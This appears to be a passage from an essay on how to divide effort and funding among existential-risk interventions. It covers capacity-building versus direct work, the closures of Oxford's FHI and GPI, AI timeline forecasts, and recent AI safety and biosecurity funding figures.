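Opinions differ on how easily employers could fill the jobs. One review estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 and argues that the main shortage is of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers. On that view, another junior researcher adds little. 80,000 Hours replies that some jobs attract hundreds of applicants and still go unfilled because few applicants have what the employer wants, and that the best applicant is often much better than the second best. Employers could help settle this by saying whom they would otherwise have hired.

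A model of cost-effectiveness then has to convert extra people into an amount of research, and the result can depend more on how it treats time than on anything else. Consider two hypothetical programmes that each add two researchers with 30-year careers, one by training professionals who start now and the other by recruiting students who start in eight years. Both add 60 years of research. If research loses 20% of its value for every year of delay, perhaps because early work shapes a young field, the professionals' 60 years are worth about ten years of research done today and the students' about 1.7. At a 3% loss, the students' work would be worth about 31 years. A donor who accepts every measured fact about both programmes could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the rate of loss assumed.

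None of these calculations measures the effect on the risk itself. Kidd points out that nobody can observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term, and that substitute measures can mislead. People in the field disagree even about some of its best-known work. For example, some think reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers, made AI safer, while others think it did harm.

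### Two institutes that closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom and helped establish existential risk as a subject. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* reported that the faculty had not publicly explained the freeze.

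Most of what outsiders know about the decline therefore comes from the institute's own side. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate but his institute couldn't survive*, Sandberg thinks FHI might have needed to put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. If so, FHI neglected relationships that are a form of capacity even though they produce no research.

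When FHI closed, a commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* named the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as the closest thing to it at Oxford. GPI closed fifteen months later, at the end of July 2025, after seven years. It gave no reason in its account of its history. Its outside support included two grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) totalling about £2.4 million for operating costs.

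Much of what the two institutes built survived their closures. The Global Priorities Institute published research agendas for others to take up, and papers including Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* and Trammell's work on patient donors. It also trained economists, and lists 14 placements of its alumni at universities such as Stanford, MIT and Zurich. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) says that AI companies, government agencies and specialised research centres now study topics that once barely had a place in a single philosophy department. FHI has an interest in claiming credit for this, and some of those organisations would surely have become interested in AI without it. But the Centre for the Governance of AI is a clear example of lasting capacity, since it began inside FHI, became independent and continued after FHI closed.

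The closures ended things that are harder to list, such as the working groups, the use of the university's name, and posts for people whose research fits no ordinary department. A former member can continue a paper elsewhere, but can't easily hire four colleagues to work on the next one. Two institutes are too few to estimate how long such places last, but they suggest that funding is a poor measure of an institute's security when its host can forbid it to raise or spend money.

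### How long political attention takes

Political attention takes longer to build than a training programme. The Global Priorities Project points out that scientists recognised the risk of climate change in the 1950s, but governments didn't set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change until 1988. The Paris Agreement came 27 years after that. The delay has lasting effects, because warming lags emissions by 25 to 50 years, and about 40% of the peak concentration of carbon dioxide will still be in the air a thousand years later.

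The climate panel also shows that drawing attention to a risk doesn't necessarily reduce it. Nearly 30 years after governments created the panel, greenhouse gas concentrations were higher than they had been for hundreds of thousands of years. They might have been even higher without the panel, but its existence doesn't show that.

A narrower aim can take less time. The international protocol against blinding laser weapons came into force 12 years after the idea was first raised. But if a risk's deadline had a 10% chance of arriving each year, a treaty that took 12 years would have only about a 28% chance of being in time, and a process that took 30 years about 4%. Campaigns in general probably do worse, since both of these examples eventually led to a panel or a protocol, and many proposals lead to neither.

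Finland's foreign ministry paid for the Global Priorities Project's 2017 report and hosted a workshop for it. The report recommended declarations, further reports, training courses, a political representative for future generations and a UN office for existential risk. Five years later the United States passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an assessment of such risks, but this doesn't show that the report influenced the Act. An assessment reduces risk only if an agency uses it to change what it stores, rehearses or forbids.

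Attention to AI has gone further. 80,000 Hours lists export controls, international meetings and government institutes in the United States and Britain among the results of concern about AI safety. These institutes test AI systems, which is closer to direct work than issuing a declaration. But they deal with only one risk, so they do not replace the general office that the Global Priorities Project wanted. The older institutes also had some access to governments. FHI advised the British Parliament and the United Nations, and GPI researchers contributed to a UN consultation on governing AI. Documenting this access is much easier than finding out whether it changed any official's decisions.

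### When capacity-building backfires

A training programme can supply people to the companies that create the risk. Chris Clay collected the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, most of them in AI safety. He roughly estimated that 4.5% of these people, or about 30, worked at leading AI companies outside the teams explicitly responsible for safety. Every fellowship ought to track this number, though some of those 30 may do harmless or useful work, and some would have joined the companies anyway.

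Suppose a programme causes 40 extra people to work on safety and 5 extra people to work on making AI more powerful. It does harm overall if, on average, each of the 5 does more than eight times as much harm as each of the 40 does good. Supporters of field-building argue that a few exceptional people achieve far more than the rest. If that is true of safety researchers, it is presumably also true of people who make AI more powerful, so a single recruit could justify a programme or cancel its benefits, depending on which work they choose.

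Bergal cites Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of the substantial harm that can come from groups concerned with catastrophic risks. She still thinks their work has been very positive overall, though she presents this as her best guess and doesn't give the full argument. 80,000 Hours likewise says it has seen field-building go well much more often than it has seen it go wrong. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because successful recruits stay in touch and answer surveys, while talented students who were put off by a first meeting never appear in the data. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that such people are hard to survey and that the most capable may be the easiest to put off.

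According to the same guide, some people think AI safety has done more harm than good so far, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. This kind of harm is especially hard to reverse because nobody can withdraw an idea once people have heard it. An earlier example is the treaty against biological weapons, which encouraged Japan's wartime programme. Before publicising a danger, organisers therefore have reason to ask who else would find it interesting, and to tell officials privately if the answer is worrying.

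An institution can also weaken other people's sense of responsibility. The Global Priorities Project describes a similar problem in geoengineering, where research on cooling the planet might reduce governments' interest in cutting emissions. A weak UN office for existential risk could have the same kind of effect. If a health ministry stopped monitoring for engineered pathogens and left the job to an office with a dozen staff and no authority, the world would be less protected than before. The office's founders could guard against this by writing down which duties stay with national governments and checking after a few years whether those governments still carry them out.

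## Which categories are most valuable at present

Choosing between these categories requires estimating what each kind of intervention would achieve now. The Global Priorities Project's 2017 report describes one attempt to make that choice. More recent forecasts and spending plans show how the answer has changed, particularly for AI.

### From 107 proposals to three

The Global Priorities Project collected 107 proposals in 2016, from brainstorming by the authors and two meetings of researchers. It removed duplicates and any proposals that were too vague to imply a course of action, that only one organisation could carry out, or that gave the international community no role. Each team member then independently scored the rest, in random order, on how hard they would be to implement, how much good they would do, and how much money and effort they already received.

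The 15 proposals with the highest combined scores went forward, along with two that the team added to fill gaps in the categories. Those two are not named. The most likely candidates are the agreements on stockpiles and the catalogue of recovery knowledge, the only two of the 17 that are mainly about endurance or recovery, but this is a guess.

Neither proposal passed the next round. The team doubted that governments could distribute stockpiles fairly in a global catastrophe, and didn't know whether large ones were worth their cost. It thought the catalogue would work better as a standalone project and overlapped with existing work. The objections to the catalogue are mostly about who should carry out the work. Because both sets of objections concern particular proposals, they are weak evidence that endurance and recovery are worth less than prevention.

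Six proposals remained. The team reduced the World Bank's emergency fund for pandemics to a side note and dropped a large increase in research funding after feedback at a workshop. It also dropped an agreement between scientific publishers on research that others could misuse, partly because export controls might make it unnecessary. That left geoengineering governance, exercises for engineered pandemics, and international attention to existential risk.

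Two of these are risk-specific and the third is cross-cutting. Geoengineering governance is prevention, the exercises are response, and attention could help at several stages. All three mainly build capacity, and none is mainly about endurance or recovery.

The preference for capacity-building may partly reflect the team's audience. The team was writing for diplomats, with money from a foreign ministry, and diplomats mostly produce agreements, exercises and declarations. A team choosing projects for engineers might have picked three pieces of direct work. The scores were also the team's own judgements, since nobody had measured what any of the proposals would achieve. The team says that another group would very likely have produced a different list.

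### Older judgements and what has changed

The Global Priorities Project thought the ideal global strategy probably mixes cross-cutting and risk-specific work. It expected cross-cutting work to be more neglected, because it can require coordination between parts of government that usually work separately. It thought capacity-building often suits emerging or poorly understood risks, because nobody yet knows what specific steps to take. It saw direct work as especially feasible for better-understood risks, such as climate change and nuclear war, and also as a way to show that a new idea is workable.

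The commenter on Carey's post, writing around 2016, thought capacity-building was then plausibly quite important compared with direct work. Wiblin (2016), in *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects*, favoured targeted work on existential risk and the promotion of peace and wisdom. Another early forum commenter thought perhaps 200 people in the effective altruism and rationalist communities were willing to work on such problems. This commenter proposed putting more than half of the effort into AI and engineered pandemics, much of the rest into finding new technological risks, and only a couple of per cent into bunkers and lunar colonies.

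These judgements suited a tiny field that knew little about its subject and seemed to have plenty of time. The AI field has since changed in all three respects. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back the organisation's early work on AI, so it mostly funded training and new research centres. By early 2025, it thought technical AI safety had enough useful lines of research and was constrained mainly by money and talent.

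By the Global Priorities Project's rule, AI is therefore closer than it was to the risks for which direct work is feasible. The talent shortage is still a reason to train people, but funders can now also pay for research that someone already knows how to do.

The rule applies to each risk separately, and new risks keep appearing. The letter mentions work on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might fail to recognise because they would be built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. The case for capacity-building is still much as it was in 2017 for a danger that few people have studied.

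### Planning without knowing the date

The right amount of capacity-building for AI also depends on when transformative AI arrives. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between "short" and "long" timelines. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if their goals were wrong, and that double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median arrival date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

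Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range has to assume most of the others are wrong. Many of those people also have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have done so by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years.

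The break-even rule for training also applies to these forecasts. The table shows how many times as much good a slow project must do as immediate work to match it, based on Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, his median, and the figures he reports for Kokotajlo.

| When the project pays off | On Kokotajlo's forecast | On Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2031 | 2 to 2.7 times | 1.25 times |
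| Early 2037 | About 4 times | Just under 2 times |

The two forecasts are for different levels of AI, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but the numbers are smaller than readers might expect from talk of short timelines. A training programme that tripled the available work by 2031 would pass the test on either forecast. A treaty that took until 2037 would be much less likely to pass it on Kokotajlo's.

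Other forecasts are more extreme. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI systems resembling a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. If he is right, a project that first produces results in 2031 is nearly worthless. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work, so on his view even a 15-year project is more likely than not to finish in time.

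An early date favours direct work on AI, response measures that are ready to use, and quick kinds of capacity-building, such as helping experienced professionals change jobs. A late date favours new research fields, institutions and treaties. It also favours resilience to other disasters, because there are more years in which they could happen. For resilient foods, Sandberg used a 0.5% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war, which amounts to about 2.5% over five years and 7% over fifteen.

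Ord recommends hedging against AI coming soon, by giving that possibility more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be less prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. He thinks people who already work on the AI transition may hedge too much, but he isn't sure because it is hard to see everything they are working on.

Forethought suggests multiplying each scenario's probability by the "leverage" of work aimed at it, meaning how much good the work does if that scenario happens. On Ord's forecast, work aimed at the next five years needs four times the leverage of work aimed at later dates to be equally valuable. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it needs no more leverage than work aimed at later dates.

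Work can have a large effect now because few people are doing it. Ord thinks that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the chance that a slow project will finish too late. This favours direct work, but he points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

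The world would also have changed by a late date. By 2035 the United States will have a different president, other companies may lead in AI, and China may make much better chips. Ord therefore advises people planning for late dates to be less keen on plans tailored to today's circumstances. Close ties with one company could be very useful in 2028 but useless by 2035, while a team that understands several technologies could move to whatever matters then. This is a reason for at least some slow capacity-building to be cross-cutting.

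### If AI systems do the research

Training people takes years, and AI systems may be doing much of the research by the time the trainees are ready. Introducing a podcast interview with Ben Todd, Qureshi reports that some leading AI researchers see a 10% chance that AI systems will begin to automate AI research within the year, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

Perhaps funders should train fewer people and save money to pay for AI research assistants later. Coefficient Giving's chief executive hints at a related worry when he quotes an old remark that people underestimate what they can do in five or ten years, then wonders in a footnote how true this will remain as AI speeds up.

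So far, though, better AI seems to have increased the demand for people. The same letter says that more capable systems made AI safety experiments more tractable, which is partly why talent became a constraint. It also says there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and a plan a funder could act on, which somebody has to close.

The effect of automation matters as much as its timing. Suppose a trained researcher has a value of one unit if AI systems haven't begun to automate research by the time she is ready, and there is a 60% chance that they have. If automation cuts her value to 0.2, her expected value is 0.52, about half what it would be without automation. If automation doubles her value because she can direct many AI systems, her expected value is 1.6. The values of 0.2 and 2 are invented, and nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

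They may each be right for different people. Someone who can run standard experiments is probably easier to replace than someone who can choose a problem, notice a misleading result or manage an organisation. If so, automation affects what programmes should teach more than whether they should exist. It would also favour experienced people who need only a few months of preparation.

### How funders and advisers divide their effort

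Coefficient Giving has published the most detailed figures. The second row of the table comes from its chief executive's letter, and the other rows come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update it published later in 2026.

| Money committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
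| Technical AI safety alone | $46 million | $157 million | No figure |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the work in the first row, slightly more than in all of 2025. If the first two rows count grants in the same way, technical research rose from 27% of the total in 2024 to 45% in 2025. Funding for everything else, including field-building, also grew, from $122 million to $194 million. So the funder has moved towards direct work without cutting back on capacity-building.

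This reading treats technical research on AI safety as direct work. The Global Priorities Project counts research into reducing risk as capacity-building, so by its definition nearly all of this money goes to capacity-building. The funder's own labels don't settle how to classify its grants. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had a grant category named "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The name sounds cross-cutting, but the category included a $2.3 million grant for fellowships in AI.

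Its work on biosecurity leans towards the later stages of a disaster. The chief executive's letter describes a plan with four parts:

- protective equipment, such as reusable respirators
- changes to buildings and infrastructure that make it harder for disease to spread
- systems that can detect a pathogen nobody has seen before
- rapid development of treatments and vaccines

These are all response measures, so they don't stop anyone from releasing a pathogen. The first two might also help people endure a pandemic that nobody could contain.

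Other donors are growing quickly too. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list for people who seek or give money in the field, forecasts that Longview Philanthropy's giving will rise from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and that of the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, from nothing to $250 million. The bulletin's figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with more than half of each total coming from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are the compiler's estimates, and some money may be counted twice. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

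80,000 Hours mainly allocates staff time and readers' attention. In April 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping the arrival of AGI go well and do little or no research on careers in other areas (*We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). Two months later it reorganised its problem list into a more unified ranking and included more problems related to AI (*Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*, 2025). By January 2026, the first three entries were power-seeking AI systems, extreme concentration of power, and engineered pandemics, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

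Forethought contributes research. In its letter, Coefficient Giving describes Forethought as a good place for big-picture work on preparing for transformative AI. Such work is capacity-building under the Global Priorities Project's definition.

These organisations do not all agree about timing. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking says their own timelines have shortened. 80,000 Hours changed its announcement in January 2026 from "AGI by 2030" to "AGI within the next decade", because it had come to think 2030 to 2035 was more likely than any earlier date. An organisation can therefore concentrate on AI without expecting transformative AI soon. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates.

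### Concentrating on AI or keeping a wider portfolio

80,000 Hours gives three reasons for its change: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, people can still influence it before laws and norms are in place, and 80,000 Hours is well placed to help them do so. Anyone who thinks AI is by far the largest risk has a further reason to favour work that addresses it. The field is also still small. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control.

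It adds that for many other risks the number of people working on them is in the tens, which could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose that doubling the number of people working on any risk cuts that risk by the same fraction. The value of one more person is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the number already working on it. If AI is a 10% risk with 1,000 people, the next person would do more good working on a risk with 30 people if that risk is larger than 0.3%. On Ord's estimates, many natural risks would fail this test, but engineered pandemics might pass, depending on how many people one counts as working on them.

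80,000 Hours admits that its decision to focus on AI is a bet that might fail, and that it will leave other areas more neglected. It would like someone else to set up a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It will still cover other risks where they overlap with AI, judging work by how much it would help AI go better rather than by how closely it relates to AI. Defences against pathogens designed with AI pass this test, but plans for feeding people after a volcanic eruption probably don't.

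The best argument for keeping some of that work is that the first steps are cheap. Telling national leaders how they could feed people without sunlight would cost a tiny fraction of what is now spent on AI safety. If transformative AI takes 30 years to arrive, the world would be better prepared throughout that time. Larger projects, such as a staffed refuge, are harder to justify because much of their value depends on decades of use.

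The source of the money is another reason to spread it. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next $40 billion a year depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. If the AI boom ended before those listings, powerful AI would probably arrive later, leaving more time for slow projects, but much of the money to fund them might never appear. Donors could hedge against this by funding some slow work and some work on other risks while money is plentiful.

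### The next dollar and the whole budget

A category can deserve most of the world's effort and still be a poor use of the next dollar. Suppose a community has $100 million to divide between AI and all other risks. Within each area, every doubling of the budget does the same amount of good, but a doubling for AI does four times as much good as a doubling for the other risks combined. The best division is then $80 million for AI and $20 million for the rest. If AI already has $95 million and the rest have $5 million, the next dollar does nearly five times as much good on the other risks as it does on AI.

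The Global Priorities Project dropped a prize for better pandemic surveillance because it thought existing funding was sufficient, so more money might have only a small effect.

Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalise returns in this way, by moving money towards the area where the next dollar would do more good. On the figures above, biosecurity received 15% of the combined total for AI and biosecurity in 2024, and 16% of the increase in that total in 2025, so the new money was split in roughly the same proportion as the old. That would be right if returns fell at similar rates in both areas, but the totals aren't enough to tell whether they did.

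Coefficient Giving now thinks that comparing only existing projects misses some of its best opportunities. Many grants that turned out far better than the typical grant had no obvious recipient at first. Staff had to find a founder or help create an organisation before there was anything to fund. This matters most for neglected categories such as resilience, where a shortage of good applications may mean that nobody has built the organisations that would apply.

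Creating organisations takes a lot of staff time, which is scarcer at Coefficient Giving than money. In March 2026 its chief executive said that spending on AI might not rise much that year, because he would prioritise longer-term growth if the two conflicted. Within months the funder expected to commit over $1 billion. It has since founded or enlarged several organisations with very large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group. A funder in this position may find it more useful to ask how best to use an additional hour of staff time than an additional dollar.

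### One person's choice

If a community wants to put 70% of its effort into catastrophes that might come early and 30% into those that might come late, it would be better for seven members in ten to work on urgent projects and three on slow ones than for every member to split the week that way. A new research field needs people who work on it for years, and a day and a half a week from everyone might never produce one.

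Whether someone should do direct work now or build capacity first depends on what they could achieve. Qureshi reports Todd's view that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, and contrasts a recent graduate with a senior government official. The official can influence decisions this year, but the graduate may have little to offer until she has trained, so training could be her best option even if timelines are fairly short. Todd suggests asking when one's own impact will peak, and according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he thinks people still have time to improve their position on all but the shortest timelines.

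Similar reasoning applies to the choice of risk. Even after narrowing its own focus, 80,000 Hours doesn't think everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI. An experienced volcanologist might do more good by preparing for eruptions than by starting again in machine learning. The Global Priorities Project recommended work on building international attention only to people with particularly good opportunities or suitable skills, and advised them to stay in close contact with experts.

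One person can usually treat everyone else's choices as fixed and look for the most useful gap. An organisation that advises thousands of people can't treat those choices as fixed, because its advice changes how many people work on each problem. A single graduate leaving nuclear policy for AI has little effect on nuclear policy, but an adviser who persuades 30 specialists to make the same move could remove most of the staff from a field with only tens of people.
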